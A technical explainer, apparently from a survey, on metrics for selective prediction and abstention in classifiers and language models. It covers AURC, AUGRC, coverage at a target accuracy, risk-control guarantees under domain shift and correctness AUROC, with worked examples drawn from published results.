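P has higher accuracy and AUROC than Q, but it scores better on only one of the five area measures, AUGRC. P also scores better on AUGRC than the ten-answer example, where the answers are much better ranked but fewer are correct. Whether P should score better there depends on how much accuracy a user would trade for a better ranking, and the AUGRC formula fixes that trade-off in advance.

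Unlike normalized AURC, AUGRC is not corrected for base accuracy. A perfect ranking scores (1 − a)²/2 and a random one (1 − a)/2, and both rise as accuracy falls. Rescaling AUGRC so that these two scores become 0 and 1 gives 2 × (1 − AUROC), which contains no information beyond AUROC. The corresponding version of the prediction-rejection ratio is 2 × AUROC − 1, which is 0.58 in the ten-answer example instead of 0.62. The "prediction-rejection ratios" in two papers may therefore be different quantities if only one paper keeps abstentions in the denominator.

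### How often the choice changes a ranking

Traub and colleagues tested how much replacing AURC with AUGRC changes the ranking of confidence scores. They ranked 13 scores, including MaxProb, on six image datasets, which range from house numbers to wildlife photographs and tissue slides. To check that the rankings were stable, they recomputed them on 500 random resamples of each test set. The change of metric altered the top three scores on five of the six datasets.

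Some of that change may come from tuning, because for this comparison Traub and colleagues chose the settings of several methods separately for each measure. Their appendix also ranks the methods on the original test sets with the same settings under both measures. In that ranking, the methods in the top three differ between the measures on only two of the six datasets, CIFAR-10 and the house numbers.

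They also report substantial differences between AURC and AUGRC rankings under distribution shift, but some of the largest again come from tuning methods separately for each measure. On the shifted wildlife photographs, one method based on DeepGamblers ranked fourth by AURC and tenth by AUGRC, but tenth by both when it used the same settings for both measures.

One score ranked ninth by AURC but fourth by AUGRC when the test of a CIFAR-10 classifier included kinds of object from CIFAR-100 that it had not been trained on. The published AUGRC values in that test range only from 0.163 to 0.168, so the ranking depends on small differences. No score beat MaxProb consistently across all the experiments.

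On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, by contrast, AURC and AUGRC ranked all 13 scores the same way once the settings matched. MaxProb's AUGRC rose from 0.005 on clean images to 0.068 on corrupted ones, so the system as a whole did much worse. One likely reason for the agreement is that corrupted images produce many more errors, so a few confident errors have less influence on AURC. If so, the choice between the two measures would matter more for accurate models than after a large fall in accuracy.

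All of this evidence comes from image classification. It shows that the two measures can disagree on real data, but not how often they do in question answering.

### Scoring the system or the ranking

For a single set of answers from one model, most of these choices don't change which confidence score ranks best. Excess AURC, normalized AURC and the prediction-rejection ratio always rank scores in the same order as AURC, because the oracle and random areas are the same for every score. AUGRC always ranks them in the same order as AUROC for a similar reason. *One Score, Two Decisions* confirms the AUGRC formula to within 0.00001 on its own results, so it reports AUROC and doesn't treat AUGRC as independent evidence.

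The corrections matter when base accuracy differs between domains or models. For example, in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, and also tested them on three other datasets. One method, Rewarding Doubt, trains a model to state its confidence. Yu and colleagues' own method, CSR, rewards a model's sampled answers for agreeing with each other when they are right and disagreeing when they are wrong.

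The table shows results for three versions of Mistral, an open language model, on NQ-Open. The last column gives the AUGRC calculated from the formula, assuming that accuracy and AUROC were measured on the same answers.

| Version | Base accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42% | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 19% | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| CSR | 43% | 0.76 | 0.22 |

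Rewarding Doubt has the best AUROC of the five versions that Yu and colleagues tested, but the worst AUGRC when calculated with the formula. AUROC and normalized AURC measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUGRC is more useful for choosing a system to answer questions, because it penalizes a model that gets four questions in five wrong.

Language model papers don't follow a single convention. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues reviewed, 146 evaluate uncertainty by how well it predicts whether an answer is correct, and 81 of these report only ranking measures. The survey's list of ranking measures includes AUROC, AURC and the prediction-rejection ratio, but not excess AURC or AUGRC.

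Papers from 2026 also vary in whether they correct the area for base accuracy. *Knowing When Not to Answer*, on scientific reasoning, reports plain AURC and selective risk at 80% and 90% coverage. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* describes AURC as a popular summary, and *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* presents it as the summary of performance at all operating points. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* uses excess AURC and describes it as a unitless measure between 0 and 1, although a unitless value can still depend on base accuracy. Yu and colleagues report accuracy, AUROC and expected calibration error in their main results.

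## Coverage at a target accuracy

The area-based measures average over many coverages, most of which a given user would never choose. Someone who runs a question answering system may instead require that, for instance, at least 80% of its answers be right, and want to know how many questions it can answer while meeting that requirement. Coverage at a target accuracy, written Cov@t, is the largest coverage at which selective accuracy is at least t.

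The measure has several names. Cattelan and Silva use the term "selective accuracy constraint". *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, by Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues, reports coverage at a fixed error rate, or risk, so its coverage at 20% risk is the same as Cov@80. *ASPEST* (2023), which combines abstention with asking people to label selected examples, defines the maximum coverage at a target accuracy and counts it as zero if no threshold meets the target. It also defines the reverse measure, the maximum accuracy at a fixed coverage.

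### Why the definition takes the largest coverage

The selective accuracies of the ten-answer example are:

| Answers given | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark of the last one | R | R | W | R | R | R | W | R | W | W |
| Selective accuracy | 100% | 100% | 67% | 75% | 80% | 83% | 71% | 75% | 67% | 60% |

Accuracy is at least 80% when the system gives one, two, five or six answers. The largest of these is six, so Cov@80 is 60%. Accuracy is below 80% at three and four answers, so an evaluator who started from the most confident answer and stopped when accuracy first fell below the target would count only two answers and report 20%.

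If we take the largest coverage that meets the target accuracy, a mistake among the system's most confident answers doesn't rule out a high score, but accuracy may still fall below the target at a stricter threshold.

Ties can also change the result, since a threshold admits either all the answers with the same score or none of them. If the answers at ranks 5 to 8 were tied, the system could not give exactly five or six answers, and Cov@80 would fall from 60% to 20%. *One Score, Two Decisions* reports a severe example with Exomiser, a program that ranks candidate genes for patients with rare diseases. So many cases shared the top score that no threshold could pick out the most confident tenth.

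### The ceiling set by base accuracy

Suppose a system answers a share c of n questions. It gives c × n answers, and at most a × n of them can be right, because the model has no more right answers than that. Selective accuracy is therefore at most a/c. For it to reach t, c must be no more than a/t, which gives:

Cov@t ≤ min(1, a/t).

A perfect ranking reaches this ceiling, rounded down to a whole number of questions. In the ten-answer example, the formula gives 0.6/0.8 = 75%. Eight answers would include at least two wrong ones, so the maximum is seven. The example's confidence score falls one question short of that.

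| Base accuracy | Ceiling on Cov@90 | Ceiling on Cov@80 | Cov@80 with random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 67% | 75% | 0% |
| 40% | 44% | 50% | 0% |
| 20% | 22% | 25% | 0% |

The last column assumes a large test set, where a random ranking has the same selective accuracy at every coverage. The random ranking's Cov@80 jumps from 0% to 100% as base accuracy passes 80%, although the ranking is equally uninformative above and below that point. A weak confidence score behaves in much the same way, so coverage can fall sharply when base accuracy drops from just above the target to just below it.

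*One Score, Two Decisions* recommends checking the highest coverage a model could reach at the target accuracy before comparing confidence scores. Its test cases include patients with ultra-rare diseases, for whom eight small language models named the right disease first at most 4.6% of the time. If half the answers given had to be right, none of these models could answer more than 9.2% of cases, even with a perfect confidence score, because the score only selects which answers to give and doesn't correct them. Raising this limit requires a more accurate model, a lower target or a looser definition of success, such as having the right disease among the top five.

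### Scores of 100% and 0%

When base accuracy is at or above the target, the system can answer every question and still meet the target, so every confidence score gets 100% coverage, whether it ranks answers perfectly or worse than chance. In Cacioli's tests, DeepSeek-R1's most confident answers were mostly wrong, but its Cov@80 was 100% because its base accuracy was above 80%.

At the other extreme, a confidence score can have a Cov@80 of 0% and still rank answers usefully. For example, if ten answers are marked W R R R W R W W W W, selective accuracy peaks at 75% with four answers, so Cov@80 is zero. Yet right answers outrank wrong ones in 19 of 24 pairs, the same as in the original example, where Cov@80 was 60%. A user with a lower target might also value answering only four of the ten questions, which raises accuracy from 40% to 75%.

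Qwen2.5-VL-32B, one of the models in *One Score, Two Decisions*, shows the same problem on real cases. Its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers well on ultra-rare diseases, with an AUROC of 0.90. Its accuracy rose from 4.3% overall to 16% at 16% coverage, the coverage that its confidence levels could resolve. Coverage at a 50% accuracy target does not reflect that improvement.

Coverage can also be zero because of the confidence score rather than low accuracy. Cattelan and Silva plot the risk-coverage curve of EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate image classifier whose error rate does not fall below 5% at any coverage, so its coverage at a target error rate of 2% is zero. After they tuned the classifier's confidence score without retraining it, it reached the same target at 55.3% coverage. Reporting base accuracy and the ceiling beside Cov@t lets readers distinguish such a case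 from one where the target was unattainable.

### A fixed target on corrupted images

Cattelan and Silva also measured how coverage changes when images are corrupted but the target accuracy stays fixed. They tested ResNet-50, another image classifier, on photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five levels of severity, and set the target at its accuracy on clean images, 80.84%.

At the second level of severity, base accuracy fell to 58.90%. The classifier could still reach the target accuracy of 80.84% on 52.31% of the images using MaxProb, and on 58.58% using the best tuned score. That score is the largest of the classifier's raw outputs after they are rescaled by their overall size, with settings chosen on clean images only. The highest possible coverage at the target was about 73% (58.90 / 80.84).

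Coverage fell from 100% on clean images to 52% on corrupted ones. The clean result would have been 100% with any confidence score, because the target equalled base accuracy. Of the 48 percentage points lost, about 27 would have been lost even with a perfect ranking of the classifier's answers. The other 21 were lost because MaxProb ranked the answers on corrupted images imperfectly, but this doesn't show whether its ranking was worse than on clean images. At the highest severity, where accuracy was 26.51%, the classifier could answer only 33% of the images at the target accuracy, even with a perfect confidence score.

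The gap between scores also depends on the kind of shift. On ImageNetV2's newly collected photographs, accuracy was 69.77% and the coverage ceiling was 86%. MaxProb reached 76.24% coverage and the best tuned score reached 78.66%. That gap of 2.4 points compares with 6.3 points on the corrupted images.

### Strict targets rest on few answers

A stricter target requires more correct answers to offset each confident error. A system that has made m errors can meet a target accuracy t only if it has given at least m/(1 − t) answers. Each error therefore requires a total of at least five answers at an 80% target and 100 at a 99% target.

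The effect of one extra error on Cov@t also depends on how quickly the curve crosses the target. Let e be the error rate among the answers just beyond the current threshold. Each of those answers adds e errors on average but also allows 1 − t more, so the system uses up its allowance at a net rate of e − (1 − t) per answer. One extra error above the threshold then reduces the number of answers by about:

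1 / (e − (1 − t)).

If the target is 80% and half of the next answers are wrong, one error reduces the number of questions answered by about three. If the target is 99% and 3% of the next answers are wrong, one error reduces it by about 50. On a test of 1,000 questions, a single wrong mark would then move Cov@99 by about five percentage points.

Marking errors can make a strict target unreachable. If a marker rejects 2% of right answers at every level of confidence, measured selective accuracy can't stay above 98%, and Cov@99 will be close to zero even for a model that never makes a mistake.

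Terven and colleagues provide an extreme example of how few answers a selective accuracy figure can be based on, though they fixed their thresholds in advance. When they required an estimated 85% chance of being right, their original filter let through two answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, both right, and one answer to 500 NQ-Open questions, which was wrong. Measured selective accuracy was therefore 100% on TriviaQA and 0% on NQ-Open.

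### Visual question answering at 1% risk

Dancette and colleagues studied systems that answer questions about images. They took familiar questions from VQA v2, a standard dataset, and new ones from AdVQA, a dataset of questions people wrote to make existing models fail. The table gives coverage for OFA-Large, the strongest model they tested, on familiar questions alone and on a mixture with 10% of its questions from AdVQA. The selector is a small neural network used as a calibrator.

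| Permitted error rate | MaxProb, familiar only | MaxProb, 10% new | Selector, familiar only | Selector, 10% new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.3% | 1.3% | 32.9% | 25.4% |
| 5% | 53.8% | 43.7% | 59.4% | 51.1% |
| 10% | 75.3% | 66.0% | 77.5% | 69.7% |

Base accuracy fell only from 77.8% to 74.8%, so the highest possible coverage at 1% risk dropped slightly, from 79% to 76%. But MaxProb lost more than nine-tenths of its coverage at 1% risk, compared with about an eighth at 10% risk. The conclusion that MaxProb fails under this shift is therefore much stronger at 1% risk than at 10%, even though the answers and confidence scores are the same.

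A small share of new questions can greatly reduce coverage because a 1% risk target allows so few errors. The mixture contained about 50,000 questions, of which 5,000 came from AdVQA. Answering 16.3% of the mixture at 1% risk would permit roughly 80 errors. Judging from the two base accuracies, the model got about 2,600 of the AdVQA questions wrong. If 3% of those wrong answers had very high confidence, they would use up the whole allowance, even if the system made no mistakes on familiar questions.

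The selector gave fewer of these errors high confidence and kept 25.4% coverage. That advantage is convincing because it rests on more than 12,000 answers. Small differences among the MaxProb results are less reliable. OFA-Base, a smaller version of the model, had 0.01% coverage at 1% risk, or about five questions, but 36.1% at 5% risk. When Dancette and colleagues gave OFA-Base more training data and tested it only on familiar questions, its coverage rose from 3.5% to 14.9% at 1% risk, but by half a percentage point at 5% risk.

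### Choosing the threshold with or without the test labels

Evaluators usually compute a published Cov@t by searching over thresholds on the labelled test set. They sort the answers by confidence, check which are right and pick the threshold that gives the largest coverage with accuracy of at least t. A deployed system can't choose its threshold this way, because nobody has marked its future answers. The published figure is therefore the coverage the system could have reached on the test set with the best possible threshold.

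This choice makes the result look somewhat better than it should, even without domain shift. In the ten-answer example, the best threshold comes after rank 6 because, by chance, the answer at rank 6 was right and the one at rank 7 was wrong. Another ten questions from the same source would give a different pattern of right and wrong answers. Jürgens and colleagues warn that a threshold set to match the target exactly on held-out data can also miss the target on new data, because of chance variation in the held-out sample.

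A larger problem is that a fixed threshold can miss its target accuracy under domain shift, even if the confidence score separates right from wrong answers as well as before. Suppose the target is 90%, and 70% of a model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones have confidence above the threshold. With a base accuracy of 80%, the system answers 60% of questions and gets 93% of those right. If base accuracy falls to 40% while both rates stay the same, it answers 40% of questions and gets only 70% of those right.

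Cov@t hides this failure because choosing a new threshold on the new labels restores the target accuracy, so the whole loss appears as lower coverage. With a threshold fixed in advance, accuracy, coverage or both can change, so evaluators need to report both. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* does this by finding the lowest threshold that reaches 75% accuracy on a validation set, applying it unchanged to the test set and reporting accuracy and coverage on both sets.

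Terven and colleagues' trained judge, again fitted on TriviaQA alone, released an answer only when it estimated at least an 85% chance that the answer was right. It released answers to 20.9% of new TriviaQA questions, and 88.7% of those answers were right. On NQ-Open, it released answers to only 4.3% of questions, and 66.2% of those answers were right, well short of the required 85%.

Higher coverage can also result from a threshold that has become too loose. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for an error rate of at most 10% for Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They then changed only the prompt, asking the model to reason step by step. The old threshold gave 67.4% coverage, but 20.3% of the answers were wrong. A new threshold, set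 with labelled answers from the new prompt, lowered the error rate to 6.7% and coverage to 36.0%.

Dancette and colleagues handle the problem by scoring the preset threshold directly. Their "effective reliability" gives credit for each correct answer, zero for an abstention and a chosen penalty for each wrong answer. With a penalty 100 times the credit for a correct answer, they picked the threshold that maximized this score on familiar validation questions. MaxProb scored 6.3 on familiar test questions and −2.5 on the mixture with 10% new ones, where abstaining on every question would have scored 0. The selector's score fell from 18.8 to 10.3. Coverage at 1% risk cannot show that a system would do better by abstaining on every question, because a threshold that misses the target doesn't count towards it.

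### Thresholds with a guarantee

Risk-control methods leave a margin for chance when setting a threshold in advance. They use labelled calibration questions kept apart from training, and accept a threshold only if the answers scoring above it contain few enough errors to rule out, at a stated confidence level, a true error rate above the allowed limit.

The margin requires a surprising number of answers. Suppose a system makes no errors on m calibration questions that it answers. At 95% confidence, the highest error rate consistent with that result is 1 − 0.05^(1/m). For this to fall below the permitted rate, the system needs at least:

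| Permitted error rate | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers needed without a single error | 14 | 29 | 59 | 299 |

The required sample size counts only answered questions, so a system with 20% coverage needs about five times as many labeled questions. Any error among the answers raises the requirement further.

The procedure must also correct for testing many thresholds, since one may pass by luck. Jürgens and colleagues use Geifman and El-Yaniv's selection with guaranteed risk, which tightens the test for each threshold to keep the overall chance of wrongly passing one below a chosen limit. It then picks the passing threshold with the largest coverage. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead tests thresholds from strict to loose and stops at the first one that fails. This avoids the tighter tests but can miss thresholds with larger coverage. In one run,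 the strictest threshold failed and ended the search, although looser ones would have passed.

Methods differ in what they guarantee. Jürgens and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance that the true selective risk exceeds the target, and Saeed and colleagues allow 10%. Lin and Dong's guarantee for selective question answering is weaker, because their method is proven to meet its target only on average and only as the calibration set grows without limit. They therefore recommend checking how often it fails over repeated splits of the data. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) bounds the chance that a question gets a wrong answer, counting abstentions as safe. Its guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so a threshold chosen from one set may give an error rate above the limit.

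All these guarantees assume that the calibration questions and the later ones come from the same source, or at least that their order carries no information (exchangeability). A change in the mix of questions is enough to violate this assumption. Salem and colleagues calibrated a single threshold on equal shares of easy, medium and hard ARC-Challenge questions, with a 10% error limit, then drew test sets in which half the questions were hard. The error rate for Qwen3-4B averaged 9.9% but exceeded the limit in 47% of trials.

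They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, 31% of trials still exceeded the limit. Setting a separate threshold for each difficulty group nearly eliminated the failures for this model, but this method requires knowing each question's group and having calibration questions from every group.

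Mistakes in marking the calibration answers usually reduce coverage. When Salem and colleagues randomly reversed 10% of the calibration marks, coverage for Qwen3-4B fell from 84.9% to 8.5%, because even some of the most reliable answers were then marked wrong.

### What happens to the guarantees in a new domain

Saeed and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of guaranteed thresholds under shift. Their models choose from a list of options, such as possible purposes of a bank customer's message or answers to an exam question. The researchers certified thresholds for a 10% error limit, using familiar tasks and two other tasks that stood in for new domains. They then tested three training runs of each model on nine shifted test sets, giving 27 tests per model.

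| Model and confidence score | Average coverage | Average error rate | Tests over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, MaxProb | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, learned score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, MaxProb | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, learned score | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |

The same certification procedure thus gave very different protection depending on the confidence score. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single MaxProb threshold doesn't carry over between tasks with 4 options and tasks with 77, whereas the learned score takes the number of options into account. The tests share questions across training runs, so the count of 27 overstates the independent evidence. Three of the four averages are below the limit even though some individual tests exceed it.

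A method can stay within an error limit by answering few or no questions. With a 5% limit, Saeed and colleagues' full method never exceeded it on the shifted tests, but coverage was 0.0% for the smaller model and 1.4% for the larger one. They call this success vacuous. In another test, they removed the right option from each list, so every possible answer was wrong. With a 10% limit, the method still answered about 60% of the questions.

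*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) found that conformal risk control usually failed when the new data were hard. One setup calibrated on 400 science and technology questions and tested on 400 humanities questions. In 16 runs under various shifts, the base error rate was above the permitted limit. The error rate among answered questions exceeded that limit in 14 of these runs, and in the other two the system abstained on all or nearly all questions.

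A method that keeps adjusting its threshold as the new data come in also failed in 14 of the 16 runs. It aims for a fixed error rate across all questions, including those it abstains on, and doesn't count abstentions as errors. If such a method answers half the questions and gets 10% of all questions wrong, 20% of the answers users see are wrong.

Some thresholds do transfer to a new dataset. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on LongFact, a benchmark for the factual accuracy of long texts, and applied them to FactScore, another such benchmark. The error rates stayed broadly in line with the targets, especially the strict ones, though the trade-off between error and coverage was worse than on LongFact. These results are averages over several models and come with no formal guarantee. They also don't provide a way to predict whether a given threshold will transfer.

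The rise in wrong answers under domain shift can be bounded, but the bound may be too loose to help. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows that, at any fixed threshold, the share of all questions answered wrongly can rise by no more than the largest gap in that share between the two domains at any threshold. At the loosest threshold the system answers every question, so this gap is at least as large as the fall in base accuracy. If base accuracy drops from 80% to 40%, a 10% limit on wrong answers in the original domain becomes a limit of at least 50% in the new one. Calculating the exact gap also requires labelled questions from the new domain.

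*Certify or Refuse* (2026) derives a limit on what any procedure can certify when it must guarantee both a maximum error rate r and a minimum coverage c. Suppose a share q of the new questions are of a kind that the calibration data don't contain. A valid procedure has to allow for the possibility that the model gets all of these wrong. Even if it makes no mistakes on the rest, the guarantee is possible only when

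1 − q ≥ (1 − r) × c.

This is the same ceiling as the one on Cov@t, with 1 − q in place of base accuracy. With a 10% error limit and 50% coverage, at most 55% of questions can be unfamiliar. Above that share, a valid procedure can almost never give a guarantee.

Calibrating on labelled questions from the new domain removes much of the difficulty, because the guarantee requires the test data to match the calibration data, not the model's training data. Jürgens and colleagues tested on molecules structurally different from those in training, but they calibrated on half of the test set and evaluated on the other half. The shift from training to test therefore lowered the model's accuracy without breaking the assumption behind the threshold.

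Salem and colleagues measured how many labeled ARC-Challenge questions were needed to calibrate a threshold for Llama-3.1-8B on that test. A threshold calibrated only on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, gave 28.8% coverage. Calibrating only on ARC-Challenge questions gave no coverage with 25 labels, 27.7% with 50, 55.9% with 100 and 70.4% with 500. The MMLU-Pro threshold was thus too strict for ARC-Challenge, and a few hundred labels from the new domain could recover the lost coverage.

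In their other test, from NQ-Open to TriviaQA, coverage was zero under every strategy. Salem and colleagues attribute this to differences between the datasets that prevent a threshold from transferring. But coverage was also zero with 500 TriviaQA labels and no NQ-Open data, when no threshold had to transfer. A more likely explanation is that the models made too many confident errors on TriviaQA to meet the 10% limit.

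Certifying an ambitious target accuracy at low coverage can also require far more than a few hundred labels. For ultra-rare diseases, *One Score, Two Decisions* estimates that certifying 80% accuracy at 10% coverage would take about 26,600 cases.

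## AUROC of correctness prediction

Unlike coverage at a target accuracy, the AUROC of correctness prediction is meant to measure only how well the confidence score ranks the answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.5. A value below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

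### Counting the pairs

The ten-answer example, with marks R R W R R R W R W W, has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. To find the AUROC, take each wrong answer and count the right answers ranked above it:

| Rank of the wrong answer | 3 | 7 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers above it | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 19 |

The AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. A tied pair counts as half. If the answers at ranks 5 to 8 all had the same confidence, the numerator would be 18.5 and the AUROC would be 0.77.

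AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of all right answers that the system gives against the share of all wrong answers that it gives, as the threshold loosens. In the example, each right answer raises the curve by 1/6 and each wrong answer moves it 1/4 to the right, so the area under it is again 19/24.

AUROC is undefined if every answer is right or every answer is wrong, because there are no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare. It is unreliable when there are few right answers or few wrong ones. A model that gets 98% of 500 questions right makes ten mistakes, and each mistake determines a tenth of its AUROC.

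### What a reported AUROC refers to

AUROC is better known as a measure of ordinary yes-or-no classifiers, where it shows how well the predicted probability of "yes" separates the true "yes" cases from the true "no" cases. Correctness AUROC instead asks whether the model's confidence separates its own right answers from its own wrong ones. Psychologists call this the "type 2" AUROC, and Traub and colleagues call it the "failure" AUROC. The two can differ widely for the same model, as four yes-or-no questions show:

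| Probability of "yes" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | yes | no | no | no |
| Model's answer | yes | yes | no | no |
| Confidence in that answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Mark | R | W | R | R |

The ordinary AUROC is 1, because the only true "yes" has the highest probability of "yes". The correctness AUROC is 0.33, because the one wrong answer has higher confidence than two of the three right ones.

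AUROC is also easy to confuse with AURC, for which lower is better. *Knowing More About Questions Can Help* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) describes its "AUROC" as the area under a graph of risk against coverage, which is the definition of AURC. The paper's numbers fit the ordinary meaning of AUROC better. It reports an "AUROC" of 0.929 for the best calibrator on a model that answered 25.5% of questions correctly. At that accuracy, a random ranking has an AURC of about 0.75, so an AURC of 0.929 would be worse than chance. The figure also can't be an area under selective accuracy, which could reach only 0.60 even with a perfect ranking. Readers can run the same check on any paper that reports base accuracy.

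Zhang, Gong and Choi also report the calibrator's accuracy, meaning how often it correctly predicts whether an answer is right. A weak answering model inflates this figure. They point out that with 25.5% of answers right, a calibrator that called every answer wrong would be 74.5% accurate. It would have an AUROC of 0.5 and be useless for choosing which questions to answer. Their best calibrator's 91.6% accuracy on this model should therefore be compared with 74.5%, not 50%. If the answering model's accuracy fell from 80% to 50% and then to 20%, the accuracy of the best constant guess would fall from 80% to 50% and then return to 80%, with no change in its usefulness.

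### The argument that AUROC is independent of base accuracy

People often choose AUROC for comparisons across domains because it seems unaffected by how many answers are right. The argument has two premises:

1. AUROC compares one answer drawn from the right answers with one drawn from the wrong answers. It therefore depends only on how confidence is distributed within each group, and the sizes of the groups don't matter.
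2. In the new domain, the model gives more wrong answers, but the distribution of confidence among right answers stays the same, and so does the distribution among wrong ones.

If both are true, AUROC stays the same. The first follows from the definition and can be seen in the ten-answer example. Adding a second copy of each wrong answer with the same confidence lowers base accuracy from 60% to 43% and raises AURC from 0.222 to 0.367. Of the 48 pairs there are now, 38 are in the right order, so AUROC is still 0.79.

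The second premise is an assumption about the new domain, and it can fail even if the confidence score works exactly as before. Suppose a model meets two kinds of question. It has high confidence on easy ones and gets 90% of them right. It has low confidence on hard ones and gets 30% right. Its confidence has only these two levels. The new domain differs only in having fewer easy questions:

| | Familiar domain | New domain |
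|---|---|---|
| Share of easy questions | 50% | 10% |
| Base accuracy | 60% | 36% |
| Right answers with high confidence | 75% | 25% |
| Wrong answers with high confidence | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.62 |

In both domains, a high-confidence answer has a 90% chance of being right and a low-confidence one has a 30% chance. AUROC still falls in the new domain because most right answers there are lucky or partly informed answers to hard questions, and the confidence score can't separate them from wrong answers to hard questions. If accuracy had fallen but the confidence distributions among right answers and among wrong answers had stayed the same, AUROC would have stayed at 0.81. A fall in base accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how AUROC changes.

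### Harder tasks and the best possible AUROC

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) makes a related objection using signal detection theory, which describes decisions based on noisy evidence. A model uses the same evidence to choose an answer and to judge how reliable that answer is. A harder task provides less evidence for both, so AUROC can fall even if the model uses the available evidence equally well.

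We can calculate the size of this effect for the simplest version of the theory, in which an ideal observer chooses between two equally likely options and bases its confidence on the strength of the evidence. Its AUROC is about 0.80 when it gets 84% of choices right and about 0.66 when it gets 69% right. No confidence score based only on that evidence could have a higher AUROC.

Servajean and Servajean recommend a measure from psychology, meta-d′, to allow for this. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well someone can tell two options apart, in standard deviations. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ shows how much of the available information the ratings capture, with 1 as the ideal. They tested GPT-5 and two other language models on three two-way tasks, such as judging whether a sentence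 was positive or negative, with at least 10,000 trials per task. Every ratio was below 1, and some varied substantially between tasks for the same model.

The measure is designed for two-way choices, so it doesn't carry over directly to open-ended questions. Servajean and Servajean also acknowledge recent evidence that the ratio partly depends on task performance. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) avoids signal detection assumptions by dividing the information that confidence gives about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. By this measure, the model with the lowest accuracy had the most informative confidence, and results varied by domain.

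More accurate models don't necessarily have a better AUROC. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 language models on generated tasks such as matrix multiplication, where each part of the answer has one known correct value, and found no clear relationship between accuracy and AUROC across models. A single model's AUROC could still vary with its accuracy when it moves to a new domain, because differences between models could hide that effect in the comparison.

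Zhang, Gong and Choi measured AUROC across domains in question answering. They used an answering model trained on SQuAD and trained calibrators on its answers to SQuAD and Natural Questions, a set of search-engine questions. On other questions from those two datasets, MaxProb had an AUROC of 0.715 and the best calibrator 0.794. On four other datasets, the values were 0.667 and 0.721, so the calibrator's lead shrank from 7.9 to 5.4 points. Calibrator training has little effect on MaxProb, so the drop in MaxProb's AUROC probably reflects the different questions. We can't tell from these figures whether its confidence became less reliable or correct and incorrect answers to the new questions were harder to tell apart.

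### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC gives no information about how many answers are right, which is why AUGRC combines it with base accuracy.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, report results that show the practical difference. They compared ways of carrying uncertainty from one step of a language model's work to the next. Two of the existing methods they tested were AUQ, which keeps the model's confidence and explanations in memory, and UProp, which samples alternative decisions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Qwen3-8B gave these results:

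| | AUQ | UProp |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 74.8% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy at 80% coverage | 79.9% | 81.6% |
| Accuracy at 50% coverage | 84.9% | 80.8% |

AUQ has a much better AUROC, but UProp is more accurate when both answer at least 80% of questions. AUQ is better at 50% coverage, where abstaining on its lowest-ranked answers removes enough errors to make up for its lower base accuracy. Someone choosing by AUROC alone would pick the worse system for high coverage.

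In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by having every confidence score rank the same fixed answers. Base accuracy is therefore identical, and any difference in AUROC comes from the scores. This works for comparing scores within a domain, but not for comparing one score across two domains, where the answers necessarily differ.

A method can also improve the answers while making their ranking worse. Amit and colleagues compared ordinary language models with models trained to reason before answering and also prompted to reason step by step. Accuracy rose by a median of about 78%, while AUROC fell by about 12%. The reasoning models would look worse in a table that reported only AUROC.

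Because AUROC weights every misordered pair equally, it also ignores where in the ranking the mistakes are. Consider two rankings of ten answers:

- ranking S: R W R R R R R W W W
- ranking T: R R R R W W R W R W

Both have six right answers and five misordered pairs, so both have 60% base accuracy and an AUROC of 0.79. They would still serve users differently:

| | Ranking S | Ranking T |
|---|---|---|
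| Accuracy of the top four answers | 75% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the top seven answers | 86% | 71% |
| Cov@80 | 70% | 50% |
| AURC | 0.258 | 0.193 |

T is better for a user who wants only four answers, and S for one who wants as many as possible at 80% accuracy.

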